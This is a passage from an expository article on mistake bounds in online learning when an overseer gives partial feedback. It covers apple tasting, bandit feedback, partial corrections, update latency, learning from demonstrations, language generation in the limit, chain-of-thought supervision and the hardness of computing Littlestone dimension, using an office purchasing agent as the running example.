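An owner who reviews her bank statement sees what the agent bought but not what it wrongly skipped. If the agent starts by skipping every purchase above $500, it will never learn that her limit is $900, and the number of errors it can make is unbounded. Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting, because the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. Spam filters have the same problem, since users notice junk in the inbox but seldom look for good messages in the spam folder.

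The agent can get the missing feedback by occasionally buying an item it would rather skip. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, build on a method of this kind by Helmbold and colleagues. It starts from a learner that, with full feedback, would make at most M<sub>+</sub> wrong purchases and M<sub>−</sub> wrong skips. Whenever this learner would skip an item, the agent buys it anyway with probability q. These test purchases cause at most qT errors in expectation. Each wrong skip has probability q of becoming a test purchase that reveals the truth, so the agent makes at most M<sub>−</sub>/q wrong skips in expectation. With the best choice of q, the total is at most

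M<sub>+</sub> + 2√(T · M<sub>−</sub>).

The halving algorithm can make up to ten errors of either kind, so the formula gives 642 errors in 10,000 rounds. The agent can do better by preferring errors that the owner will see. For example, it could skip only items priced within $32 of the highest limit still possible. A wrong purchase below that band lowers the highest possible limit by at least $33. A wrong skip leaves at most 32 possible limits, after which the agent buys whenever any of them permits it. With full feedback, this agent would make at most 62 wrong purchases and one wrong skip, so the total for 10,000 rounds falls to 262.

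An agent that always assumes the highest possible limit needs no test purchases, because it never wrongly skips anything. It can make at most 1,023 errors, however long it runs. The agent with the $32 band has a worse guarantee over a million rounds, because its maximum rises to 2,062.

Raman and colleagues show that, for any class with finite d, a randomised learner can keep its expected errors below about 3√(dT). They also prove that the lowest achievable number of expected errors either stays below a constant, grows in proportion to √T, or grows in proportion to T. The √T case does not occur when the overseer is honest and gives full feedback.

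The middle case includes a catalogue of unlimited size in which the owner permits exactly one item, even though d is 1. Suppose an adversary has 10,000 rounds and shows 100 items, each 100 times in a row. If the agent is more likely than not to try an item at least once, the adversary makes that item forbidden. The first time the agent is more likely than not to skip an item all 100 times, the adversary makes that item the permitted one. The agent therefore makes, on average, at least 50 wrong purchases or at least 50 wrong skips. If the owner instead forbids exactly one item, the agent's only error is a purchase, which she sees.

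Randomising matters more here than with full feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives the first deterministic method that works for all classes with finite d. It makes at most on the order of √(dT log T) errors, and for some classes no deterministic learner can do better.

The gap between deterministic and randomised learners widens when the owner gives false corrections. Suppose she trusts at most one of ten suppliers and may answer falsely up to 100 times. The agent receives 1,000 orders for each supplier in turn, and she rejects everything it buys. If a deterministic agent buys more than 100 times from every supplier, she may trust none of them, and it has made over 1,000 wrong purchases. Otherwise, it bought at most 100 times from some supplier. She may trust that supplier, in which case those rejections were false and the agent wrongly skipped at least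 900 orders. An adversary can predict which case will arise with a deterministic agent, but can't predict when a randomised agent will test a supplier. Chase and Mehalel show that if the number of false corrections grows like √T, the total number of mistakes for such classes grows like T<sup>3/4</sup> for deterministic learners and only like √T, up to logarithmic factors, for randomised learners.

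Letting the agent choose the order of the items can also reduce its errors. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) gives the example of a company that reads all its job applications but learns how good an applicant is only from an interview, so it chooses carefully whom to interview next. The office agent can still learn a spending limit with one error if it starts with the cheapest item on its list. Starting with the most expensive item no longer works, because the owner never notices when the agent wrongly skips an item. If the catalogue is unlimited and only one item is permitted, the number of errors still grows roughly like √n for a list of n items, even if the agent chooses the order.

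An overseer can also look for omissions directly. In *Online Set Learning from Precision and Recall Feedback*, a 2026 paper, the learner proposes a set of items, such as a shopping list. The overseer checks one random item on the list and names one random item that should be on it. If either item exposes a fault, the ordinary learner used to build the list has made an error about that item and can learn from it, so at most d rounds expose a fault. This limit covers only faults that the two samples expose, so a list with a few wrong items can pass many times.

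### Hearing "wrong" without the right answer

When there are only two possible actions, an agent that is told it was wrong knows what it should have done. But if it must charge each purchase to one of 20 accounts, being told it was wrong still leaves 19 possibilities. Feedback that shows only whether the chosen action was right is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits, because a player sees only the result of the machine she played.

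Let A be the number of possible actions. If a class takes one error to learn with full feedback, a deterministic learner may need A − 1 errors with bandit feedback, because it may try every wrong account before the right one. Geneson and Tang (2024), in *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning*, report that in general, when A is large, bandit feedback multiplies the number of errors by at most about A ln A. Earlier work by Long showed that some classes come close to this limit. For 20 accounts and a class with d = 10, the limit is about 600 errors.

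The upper bound comes from running many copies of a learner designed for full feedback:

1. The copies vote, each with a weight, and the agent takes the action with the most weight behind it. That action has at least 1/A of the total.
2. If the overseer says "wrong", each copy that voted for the action is replaced by up to A − 1 new copies with much smaller weights. Each of them assumes that a different one of the remaining actions was right.
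3. One copy always has only correct information, so it needs at most d corrections. Its weight never falls below a known minimum.

Each error removes nearly 1/A of the total weight, and the copy with correct information has had to guess up to d times among A possible answers. The total can therefore keep falling for about A ln(A<sup>d</sup>) = dA ln A errors.

Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved a similar bound of 8A log A. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, settled the open question of whether randomising could remove the logarithm. They showed that the factor for a randomised learner is at most a constant times A. For some classes, no method can avoid a factor of this order. For example, an agent that looks for the one right account among 20 by guessing at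 random, without repeating a guess, makes 9.5 errors on average.

Under bandit feedback, the exact number of errors for deterministic learners is again the depth of a mistake tree. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) defines this tree so that each branch rules out one action instead of identifying the right one. Its depth is a poor guide to how well a randomised learner can do, because Filmus and colleagues found classes for which randomising reduces errors by a factor of order A. With full feedback, randomising at most halves them.

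False corrections also cause more errors. Filmus and colleagues show that k false corrections can add on the order of kA errors in the worst case, because the learner may have to search again through actions it had already ruled out. An overseer might instead demonstrate an acceptable action without saying whether the learner's own was acceptable. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines a separate mistake bound for this case.

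The number of errors an overseer must tolerate rises much faster if one verdict covers several actions. Suppose an agent carries out a task in r steps, with A possible actions at each step, and the overseer says only whether the whole task went right. Geneson and Tang prove that the number of failed tasks can be about A<sup>r</sup> ln A times d, again for large A. With ten possible actions per step, the number is about 23 times d if the overseer judges each step separately, but 2,300 times d if she judges three steps together. A single wrong step makes the whole task fail, and the agent can't tell which steps were wrong and which were right.

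### Correcting one part of an output

Overseers often fix one fault in a long output and leave the rest. In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) describe a biologist checking a computer's proposed family tree for six species. If the tree is wrong, she might say only that dolphins and whales belong in a group without zebras, which is easier than redrawing it. She can also choose the fault she is most certain about, so her feedback may be more reliable.

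In their model, each output has up to c parts, and the situations are independent random draws. The learner always uses a candidate that fits all the feedback so far. The overseer either accepts the whole output or corrects one wrong part, and she may choose the least helpful one every time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner nevertheless finds a candidate that errs on at most a share ε of outputs within a number of rounds of order

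(c/ε) · log(|H|/δ).

This limits the number of rounds of feedback, not the number of errors. In some cases the learner needs at least on the order of c/ε rounds before every candidate that fits the feedback has a small share of wrong parts.

The overseer's choice of which error to correct matters because correcting a serious error may teach the agent little. Suppose the agent submits a weekly plan for buying items from a list of ten, priced at $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, and the owner's limit is $50. The agent always assumes the highest limit her corrections allow, so it first plans to buy all ten. If she strikes out the most expensive item each week, the agent learns in the first week only that her limit is below $1,000, and the next plan still contains nine wrong purchases. The plans become correct only after ten weeks and 55 wrong items. If she instead strikes out the $100 item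 in the first week, the agent learns that her limit is below $100 and makes no further errors. Dasgupta and Luby use a similar example and point out that it is natural to fix the most glaring flaw.

A better learner can make up for some of this. Suppose the agent plans to buy an item if at least half of the limits that are still possible allow it. Its first plan then contains only the items up to $500. After the owner strikes out the $500 item, the agent plans to buy only the $100 and $200 items, and after the owner strikes out the $200 item, only the $100 item. It needs three corrections, and its plans contain eight wrong items in total.

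### Latency and parallel copies

Even if an overseer sees every error, the correction may take time to reach the agent. Suppose the agent makes L more decisions between an error and the update that corrects it. An adversary can repeat the same situation throughout that time, so each of the d errors turns into L + 1 errors.

The agent can keep its total errors to at most d(L + 1) by ignoring feedback on any decision it made before its latest update. After an update, it makes at most L + 1 errors before the correction for the first of them arrives. With full feedback, the Standard Optimal Algorithm needs at most d of these corrections.

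Running many copies of a system has the same effect as latency. Suppose 1,000 offices use copies of the same agent, each copy makes one decision an hour, and the developer updates them all every five hours, the shortest interval that Cursor reported for Composer. The copies make 5,000 decisions between updates. If they all serve owners with the same limit, an adversary can raise the single agent's ten errors to 50,000. Whether the setting counts as low-stakes also depends on how much harm can occur between updates.

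Delayed corrections do much less damage when situations are random than when they are adversarial. Mesterharm gave mistake bounds for both cases in *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback*. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay multiplies the regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in random ones.

The bold agent from the earlier sections shows why. When prices are independent draws from one distribution, the agent's chance of an error after n answers is at most 1/(n + 1). The copies might make 5,000 errors before the first update. In the next 5,000 decisions they make less than one error on average, in the 5,000 after that less than half an error, and so on. Over a million decisions, the expected number of errors is at most about 5,006.

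Almost all of these errors come before the first update, so a developer can avoid most of them by limiting how many decisions the copies make before the early updates. If the copies make one decision before the first update, one more before the second, and then two, four, eight and so on, the expected number of errors between any two updates after the first is less than one. For a million decisions, the expected total is below 21. This gradual release does not help against an adversary, who can wait until thousands of copies are running before presenting an unfamiliar price.

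Delay raises the bound on regret by a smaller factor than the bound on mistakes. Joulani and colleagues analyse a method that runs several independent learners and gives each new decision to one that is not waiting for feedback. With a constant delay of L, the method needs L + 1 learners, each of which receives feedback on one decision before making its next. For the 1,024 limits and 10,000 purchases, the regret bound was 186 without delay. A delay of 99 rounds multiplies the regret bound by 10, to about 1,860, and the mistake bound by 100. When the learner also receives only bandit feedback, *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) gives an algorithm whose bound on a form of regret grows by a factor of D<sup>1/3</sup> for a delay of D.

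The errors due to random audits and latency add rather than multiply. The agent makes 1/p errors, on average, up to and including the first one the overseer checks, and then continues to err until the update arrives. If B is the number of decisions between updates, the expected total is at most d(1/p + B). For the 1,000 copies with updates every five hours, checking 1 per cent of decisions gives a limit of 51,000 errors, compared with 50,000 for checking them all. Hourly updates at the same audit rate would lower the limit to 11,000.

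## Bounds for systems that generate text

Most of the bounds so far assume that each situation has one right action. An agent that writes emails to suppliers has a vast number of possible outputs, many of them acceptable. If the owner would have written "Could you deliver by Friday?" and the agent writes "Please deliver by Friday", counting every difference from her wording as an error would count an acceptable email as a mistake.

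The feedback often differs as well. Instead of judging the agent's draft, the owner may show the agent an email she wrote herself. Her email is acceptable, but the agent cannot infer from it whether its own draft was. Developers use such examples in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns from good responses to a set of prompts.

### Learning from good examples

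*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that learns only from examples of acceptable answers. Each hypothesis is a rule that specifies which answers are acceptable for every request. In each round, the agent receives a request, answers it, and then sees one acceptable answer. An error is an answer that the owner's real rule does not accept. The agent never finds out which of its answers were errors.

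In the obvious counterpart of the halving algorithm, the agent keeps every rule that accepts all the examples so far and gives the answer that most of these rules accept. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules and the agent must choose between email A and email B. Every remaining rule except the owner's accepts A, and every remaining rule except two others accepts B. The agent sends A, which is wrong, and the owner shows it B. Telling the agent that A was wrong would have left only the owner's rule, but showing it B removes just the two rules that reject B. If this happens with each new request, the agent makes 511 errors.

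Joshi and colleagues fix this with weights. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the agent gives the answer with the most weight behind it. After seeing the example, it updates each rule:

- If the rule rejects the example, its weight drops to zero.
- If the rule accepts both the example and the agent's own answer, its weight stays the same.
- If the rule accepts the example but rejects the agent's answer, its weight doubles.

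The agent therefore doubles the weight of every surviving rule by which its latest output would be an error, without knowing whether it really was one.

The total weight never rises. Each update adds the weight of the rules that accept only the example and removes at least the weight of the rules that accept only the agent's answer. The weight added is no more than the weight removed, because the agent chose the answer with the most weight behind it. The owner's rule accepts every example, so its weight never drops, and it doubles with every error. After M errors its weight is 2<sup>M</sup>, which cannot exceed the starting total of N. M is therefore at most log<sub>2</sub>N, or ten errors for 1,024 rules, which is the same limit as halving with verdicts. With emails A and B, the agent makes at most two errors, because by then the owner's rule has a weight of 4 and B has more weight behind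 it than A.

The bound is lower still if the agent may offer several drafts at once and makes an error only when none of them is acceptable. With k drafts and N rules, a version of the algorithm that multiplies weights by k + 1 makes at most log<sub>k+1</sub>N errors. For three drafts and 1,024 rules, that is at most five errors.

The usual way of training language models lacks this guarantee. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to make the examples as probable as possible. Suppose there are 200 possible emails. The owner's rule accepts 101 of them, a rival rule accepts 100, and only one email is acceptable under both. The owner always sends that one. Suppose also that the model must choose one of the two rules and spread its probability evenly over the emails that rule accepts. The rival rule fits her examples better, because it gives the shared email a probability of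 1/100 rather than 1/101. A model that chooses it writes an unacceptable email 99 per cent of the time, however many examples it sees. The weighting algorithm never errs, because it sends the shared email.

A more flexible model could copy the shared email, but Joshi and colleagues show that flexibility causes a different problem. Suppose the owner accepts only formal emails, while the rival rule also accepts casual ones. All her examples are formal. A model that can represent any distribution over acceptable emails may reproduce her examples perfectly and still write casual emails in reply to new requests, since nothing in the examples rules them out. Real language models may well generalise better, but that would have to come from how they learn, because fitting the examples does not guarantee it.

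Examples can also be much less informative than verdicts. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for situations drawn at random. In an office version of one of its cases, the agent has a plain, a warm and a formal template. One kind of owner accepts the plain template for every supplier and, depending on the supplier, also accepts either the warm or the formal one. Another kind never accepts the plain template but always accepts the other two. The agent can learn which kind of owner it has from one verdict on a plain email, and then use a single template for every supplier.

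If the owner only shows examples and never uses the plain template, the agent cannot tell the two kinds of owner apart. An adversary can exploit this when every round has a new supplier. A plain email is wrong for the second kind of owner. If the agent sends a warm email, the adversary shows a formal one, and if the agent sends a formal email, the adversary shows a warm one, so either email is wrong for the first kind. A predictable agent therefore errs for at least one of the two owners in every round, and for one of them in at least half of all rounds. The log<sub>2</sub>N bound does not apply, because an unlimited number of suppliers allows infinitely many possible rules.

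Hanneke and colleagues also compare how many verdicts or examples a learner needs for classes it can learn from either. If each request has up to three acceptable answers, halving the error rate takes about twice as many verdicts but, for some classes, about eight times as many examples.

### A new output in every round

An agent that learns from examples can reuse the owner's email when the same request comes back, but such reuse isn't allowed in language generation in the limit, a task that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the emails an owner would accept, and the learner starts with a list of candidate languages. In each round, the learner outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown, and the adversary then reveals a new string from the true language. The learner receives no requests and is never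 told whether its own strings belong to the true language.

The learner succeeds if, from some round on, it outputs only strings from the true language. It does not have to identify that language, which would be far harder. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed on any finite or infinite list of infinite languages. Verdicts would still help with larger collections. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that a learner with unlimited questions about whether particular strings belong to the language can succeed in cases where examples alone are not enough.

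This definition of success depends on when the last error happens. Kleinberg and colleagues count the errors instead, and they use two languages to show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the agent issues order numbers under one of two possible rules. Both rules allow 1 to 1,000. Above 1,000, one allows only even numbers and the other only odd numbers. The adversary reveals 1 to 1,000 first, and the agent can issue numbers from this range while any are left. In round 1,001 it has to choose an even or an odd number, and the adversary then declares the other rule correct.

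The agent has made a single error, and the adversary could delay it arbitrarily long by using a larger shared range. A careless agent that issued even numbers above 1,000 from the beginning could make 1,001 errors against the same adversary. Its last error would come in the same round as the first agent's only error, so the time of the last error does not distinguish the two agents.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat generation as a case of learning from good examples. The request in each round is the list of strings revealed so far, and an acceptable answer is any string in the true language that is not on this list. With N languages, the weighting algorithm makes at most log<sub>2</sub>N errors. The proof still works because the adversary's next string must also be new, so it was also an acceptable answer. For every N, there is a list of N languages for which an adversary can force any learner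 to make at least log<sub>2</sub>N errors, rounded down.

The same algorithm also gives the earliest possible guarantee for when the last error occurs. Whenever some unseen string belongs to every language that is still possible, that string has all the weight behind it, so the learner outputs it or another unseen string that belongs to all of them. With a finite list of languages, an overseer can therefore have both few errors and an early end to them.

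### The conflict on an infinite list

If the list of languages is infinite, no single number bounds the errors for all of them, so the bound has to depend on the position i of the true language. Kleinberg and colleagues give language i a starting weight of 1/i<sup>2</sup>, which keeps the total weight finite, and let the learner consider the first 2<sup>t</sup> languages in round t. The learner then makes at most 3 log<sub>2</sub> i + 0.72 errors. That means at most 30 errors if the true language is the thousandth on the list and at most 60 if it is the millionth.

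The learner may make these few errors over a long period. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju had earlier described a learner that makes its last error on each language by a deadline. The deadline depends on the language's position on the list and the size of its largest finite overlap with earlier languages. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for some lists, any learner that meets such deadlines, even to within a constant factor, must make at least i − 1 errors on language i. For the thousandth language, that is at least 999 errors, compared with at most 30 for the weighting algorithm.

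The proof uses languages that share long beginnings. Suppose order numbers come in series. Language 1 contains all of series 1. Language 2 contains all of series 2 and the first thousand numbers of series 1. Language 3 contains all of series 3, the first thousand numbers of series 1 and the first million of series 2, and so on. The adversary first reveals the first thousand numbers of series 1, which fit every language. The learner must then either continue with series 1, which is right only for language 1, or move to another series, which is wrong for language 1.

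If the learner moves on, the adversary chooses language 1 as the true one. The learner then makes an error in round 1,001, although language 1 has no earlier languages to overlap with and its deadline falls almost immediately. The adversary can delay this error as long as it wants by making the shared beginning longer. If the learner stays with series 1, it makes an error under every later language, and the adversary does the same with the first million numbers of series 2. A learner that meets the deadline for every early language therefore makes one error per series if the true language comes late.

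The weighting algorithm avoids this because each error doubles the weight of a late language, until the learner favours it over the early ones. A modified version of Charikar and Pabbaraju's learner meets the deadlines with at most 2(i − 1) errors, which is not many more than the proof requires. An overseer with an open-ended set of candidates still has to choose between fewer total errors and earlier convergence.

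### Bad examples

The owner might occasionally show the agent an email that breaks her own rule. The weighting algorithm would then reduce the weight of the true rule to zero and never restore it. Joshi and colleagues handle this with milder updates. The agent multiplies a rule's weight by 1 − γ if the rule rejects the example, and by 1 + γ if it rejects the agent's answer, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If k of the examples are bad, the agent makes at most

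(1 + 2γ)k + log<sub>2</sub>N / γ

errors. With γ = ½, 1,024 rules and five bad examples, this comes to 30. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same bound for language generation, along with a version for infinite lists.

The figure of 30 counts errors against the owner's real rule, whereas the bounds for false verdicts counted disagreements with her verdicts. The bound that gives 30 still grows with k, however small γ is. If one example in ten is bad, the agent could be wrong about as often as its owner under the theorem. If the owner gave verdicts instead and slipped independently at the same rate, the agent would make at most 17 errors in total on average. The bound for examples is weaker because it does not assume that the slips are independent, so it also covers an owner whose bad examples all follow the same wrong rule.

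### Errors that become rare

A learner that never stops making errors can still be useful if the errors become rare enough. In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) consider the worst-case number of errors in the first T rounds, over all languages and sequences of examples, and require that this number divided by T approach zero as T grows.

Success in the limit does not guarantee a fixed bound on the number of errors. Suppose the owner accepts every possible string except those on some finite list. An agent that outputs all strings in order will eventually get past the last forbidden one. But the list might contain its first 10,000 outputs, or its first n outputs for any n, and the agent would then err in every one of those rounds.

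On some collections, errors are always rare but never end. For example, order numbers might come in separate blocks of growing size, each with at most one invalid number. If the agent knows that it will issue 10,000 numbers, it can take different ones from a single block of more than 20,000 and make at most one error. An agent without an end date must keep moving to new blocks, and the adversary can arrange an error in each. In yes-or-no prediction with verdicts, the learner can achieve the same bound without knowing the number of rounds. If a learner can keep its errors to d over every fixed number of rounds, the Standard Optimal Algorithm keeps them to d forever.

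For generation, the best guarantee over T rounds again equals the number of errors that a tree can force. Since the learner moves first, the tree needs a branch for every string the learner might output, and the adversary needs a reply to each. If the paths of the tree may instead have any finite length, the number gives the best bound on the total errors in an endless run, which answers a question that Kleinberg and colleagues had left open. Li and colleagues relate the number for T rounds to the ordinary Littlestone dimension d, which measures how hard it is to predict whether a given string belongs to the language. If d is finite, the learner can keep its errors to the order of

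d log(1 + T/d),

and for some collections no learner can do better. With d = 10, their proof gives at most 121 errors in 10,000 rounds and 187 in a million, for a learner that knows the number of rounds in advance. A learner that predicted membership and heard a verdict each time would make at most ten.

The bound comes from counting the possible patterns of which strings belong to the language. At most 2T strings appear in T rounds, T each from the learner and the adversary. To force m errors, the adversary needs at least 2<sup>m</sup> different patterns on these strings. If the dimension is d, the number of available patterns grows only like T<sup>d</sup>, so m grows at most like d log T.

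A finite VC dimension v, which was enough in the independent and smoothed settings, is not enough here. Li and colleagues prove this with languages made of strings of 0s and 1s. Each language consists of all the finite prefixes of one infinite sequence that contains only 0s from some point on. For example, the sequence 0110000… gives the strings 0, 01, 011, 0110 and so on. If one of two strings is a prefix of the other, no language contains the longer without the shorter. If neither is a prefix of the other, no language contains both. The languages therefore cannot label any two strings in all four possible ways, so v is 1.

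Even so, an adversary can make the learner wrong in every round. It makes up a sequence as it goes and reveals longer and longer prefixes of it. If the learner's output continues the current prefix with a 0, the adversary continues with a 1, and vice versa, so every output departs from the adversary's sequence. After any number of rounds, the adversary can add 0s forever and declare the result the true language. The VC dimension doesn't capture this because it concerns only sets of strings fixed in advance.

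Finite d also keeps the regret to the order of √(dT log(1 + T/d)) when the examples fit no language. Li and colleagues construct a collection with infinite d on which the learner makes at most two errors if the examples are good, but has a regret of at least T/3 if they may be arbitrary.

### Correcting every step or only the answer

Language models often work through a problem in writing before they answer. The model produces this text, called the chain of thought, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each token on everything before it. An overseer can correct the whole chain or only the final answer.

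*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) compares two kinds of feedback. An unknown rule, from a class with Littlestone dimension d, determines the next token for any text. The rule runs for M steps from a prompt, and its last token is the answer. The learner has to predict the answer, and only a wrong prediction of it counts as an error. The overseer then reveals either all M correct tokens or only the last one.

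If the overseer reveals the whole chain, the learner makes at most d errors, however long the chain is. The proof adapts the Standard Optimal Algorithm. The learner keeps the rules that fit every chain so far and groups them by the chain each would produce for the new prompt. Any two different chains match up to some point, where their rules disagree about the next token. As with yes-or-no answers, the two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the full set of remaining rules, so at most one chain can leave the dimension unchanged. The learner predicts the chain whose group has the largest dimension, so every wrong chain lowers the dimension by at least one. The bound also counts chains that have a faulty step but a correct answer as errors, which the theorem does not require.

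If the overseer reveals only the answer, the number of errors for chains of M steps is at most of order d log(dM). With two possible tokens and d = 10, the inequality in the proof allows up to 150 errors for chains of 1,000 steps and 257 for a million steps, compared with ten when she reveals every step. Depending on the class, the number can grow in proportion to d log M, stay constant as M increases, or grow at nearly any rate in between. An earlier framework by Eran Malach learned each step separately, and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, a 2026 paper, notes that the framework's guarantees grew linearly with the length of the chain.

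The error bound grows only logarithmically here because only the last token matters and the overseer reveals it. It grows exponentially for an agent that learns only whether a multi-step task succeeded.

Full chains can make efficient learning possible even when they hardly change the best possible error bound. For rules that compare a weighted sum of the last n tokens with a threshold, that bound is of order n<sup>2</sup> whether the learner sees full chains or only answers. But under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient learner can keep its errors to a polynomial number from answers alone. Doron-Arad and colleagues give an efficient learner that uses full chains and makes on the order of n<sup>2</sup> log n errors.

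These results assume that the same prompt always leads to the same chain, but language models usually draw each token at random. Doron-Arad and colleagues show how much this randomness can matter, using a class of only two random generators. A learner that predicts single tokens has regret below a constant, while one that sees only the answer after M steps can have regret of order 2<sup>M</sup> over about 4<sup>M</sup> rounds. For 15 steps, ignoring constants, that is a regret of about 33,000 over a billion rounds.

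An overseer who corrects every step must know the right steps. She might instead train a second system to check the chains, but the checker also makes errors while it learns. *Verify to Amplify* shows that the number of these errors depends heavily on which kinds she allows. With 1,024 possible standards for a valid chain, a checker that follows the majority of the remaining standards makes at most ten errors. A checker that must never approve a faulty chain can approve only chains that every remaining standard accepts. It can make 1,023 errors, because in the worst case each needless rejection eliminates only one standard.

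### Choosing between two drafts

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare two outputs for the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons to predict which output people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. None of these bounds for generated text covers the whole process.

Littlestone's theory applies to one part of the problem, predicting which of two email drafts the owner will prefer, because that is a yes-or-no question. If the possible preference rules have Littlestone dimension d and the owner answers consistently with one of them, a learner can predict her choices with at most d errors. This bound covers only errors in predicting her choices, not errors in the emails. Suppose both drafts promise a supplier a payment date that the office cannot meet. If she chooses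 the politer one, as the learner predicted, the prediction counts as correct even though sending either draft would be an error.

The weighting algorithm of Joshi and colleagues requires acceptable examples, because the agent discards every rule that rejects one. If an overseer only picks the better of two drafts, the agent can discard rules that would have ranked them the other way, but it cannot conclude that the preferred draft was good enough to send. Their model allows quality scores from 0 to 1, but not comparisons.

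The chain-of-thought bounds require a single correct answer, which is more realistic for arithmetic than for emails, and an overseer who can supply it. The language generation setting allows many correct outputs, but it leaves out prompts and treats every string as either valid or invalid. In Kleinberg and colleagues' version and Li and colleagues' main version, the learner also receives a valid example in every round, however poor its own outputs are. But in preference training, the drafts usually come from the model itself, so if it never writes an acceptable email, the owner cannot choose one.

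## Whether the bound can be computed, and whether trained networks obey it

The bounds assume that the Littlestone dimension d is known. Mathematicians have worked it out for spending limits and price bands, but an owner with an unusual set of possible rules would have to compute it herself, and the Standard Optimal Algorithm would have to compute it for two lists of candidates in every round. Developers of AI systems instead train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights a little at a time, without computing d. Most of the proofs concern learners that work quite differently.

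### Computing d

Suppose someone writes out a class as a table, with a row for each situation and a column for each candidate. The office agent's table has 1,023 rows and 1,024 columns. To check whether a class has a dimension of at least m, a program can try each situation as the root of a mistake tree. Each situation splits the candidates into two groups, and the program checks whether both have a dimension of at least m − 1. Because d is at most log<sub>2</sub>|H|, this search goes no more than ten levels deep for the office agent, but each level multiplies the work by about 2,000, so the total could reach 10<sup>33</sup> steps. Spending limits have a formula that makes the search unnecessary, but most classes have no such formula.

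For a table of size n, the search takes quasi-polynomial time, n<sup>O(log n)</sup>, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2<sup>n</sup>. In *Optimal Mistake Bound Learning is Hard* (1998), Moti Frances and Ami Litman gave evidence that no program can compute d in polynomial time, by showing that computing d is at least as hard as computing the VC dimension. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had already shown that computing the VC dimension is among the hardest problems in LOGNP, their name for a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check and short enough to search for in quasi-polynomial time. The conclusion therefore depends on the unproved assumption that some problems in LOGNP cannot be solved in polynomial time.

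Estimating d may be no easier than computing it exactly. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, proved that for some constant ε above zero, estimating d to within a factor of 1 − ε takes almost as long as the exact search. Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, showed that no polynomial-time program can guarantee an estimate much closer than a factor of log n. A program that always answers "1" already comes within that factor, and for the office agent its answer would be wrong by a factor of ten.

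These two results depend on versions of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, N. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables.

ETH is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-generated disproof on 26 October 2026, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a simpler one a month later. Manurangsi and Rubinstein assumed that even randomised algorithms need exponential time, which is a stronger claim than ETH and is therefore also false. Their theorem still holds as a conditional statement, but it no longer gives any reason to think that d is hard to estimate.

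The disproof also does not make d easy to estimate. The proofs turn a 3-SAT problem into a question about d, so a faster method for 3-SAT does not provide a faster method for d. The improvement is also tiny in practice. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026).

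Other evidence of hardness, such as Frances and Litman's result, does not involve ETH. Manurangsi also proved that no polynomial-time program can estimate d to within any constant factor, assuming that no such program can detect a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

A neural network might learn far too many behaviours to list in a table, so a more realistic description for AI systems is a short program that computes what each candidate does in each situation. With such a description, computing d is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Manurangsi and Rubinstein note that even deciding whether d is zero is then NP-hard.

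### Making few errors without knowing d

An owner who cannot compute d can still get a bound by counting candidates, and some learners, such as Winnow, do well without computing d. It is less clear whether an efficient learner could match the Standard Optimal Algorithm on every class. Frances and Litman concluded that this is very unlikely. Manurangsi and Rubinstein are more cautious. In their view, because d is hard to compute, an efficient learner cannot commit to a specific mistake bound in advance, but this alone does not stop it from making as few errors as the best learner. They leave open whether an efficient learner can even come close.

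They also point out that the adversary has the same difficulty. If an efficient program could always choose the most damaging next situation, it could be used to build a whole worst-case mistake tree, whose depth would give d. They suggest that the mistake-bound model may therefore be too pessimistic, since a real source of situations is unlikely to solve problems that no efficient program can.

For some classes, however, efficient learners do worse when an adversary chooses the examples. Manurangsi and Rubinstein cite Avrim Blum's result that, if one-way functions exist, some class is learnable in polynomial time from random examples but not in the mistake-bound model. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

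### Unpredictable errors and unsafe answers

*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) applies the hardness results to language models trained to refuse harmful requests. In its setup, each candidate is a possible safe response, and the table records which tokens each response contains. The language model builds its response one token at a time and predicts whether each token belongs. An error is a prediction that disagrees with the safest response the model could give.

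They argue that the best possible mistake bound for the class of safe responses is its Littlestone dimension, which nobody can estimate in polynomial time. They conclude that nobody can predict how many errors the model will make on a harmful request until it has responded and someone has inspected the response.

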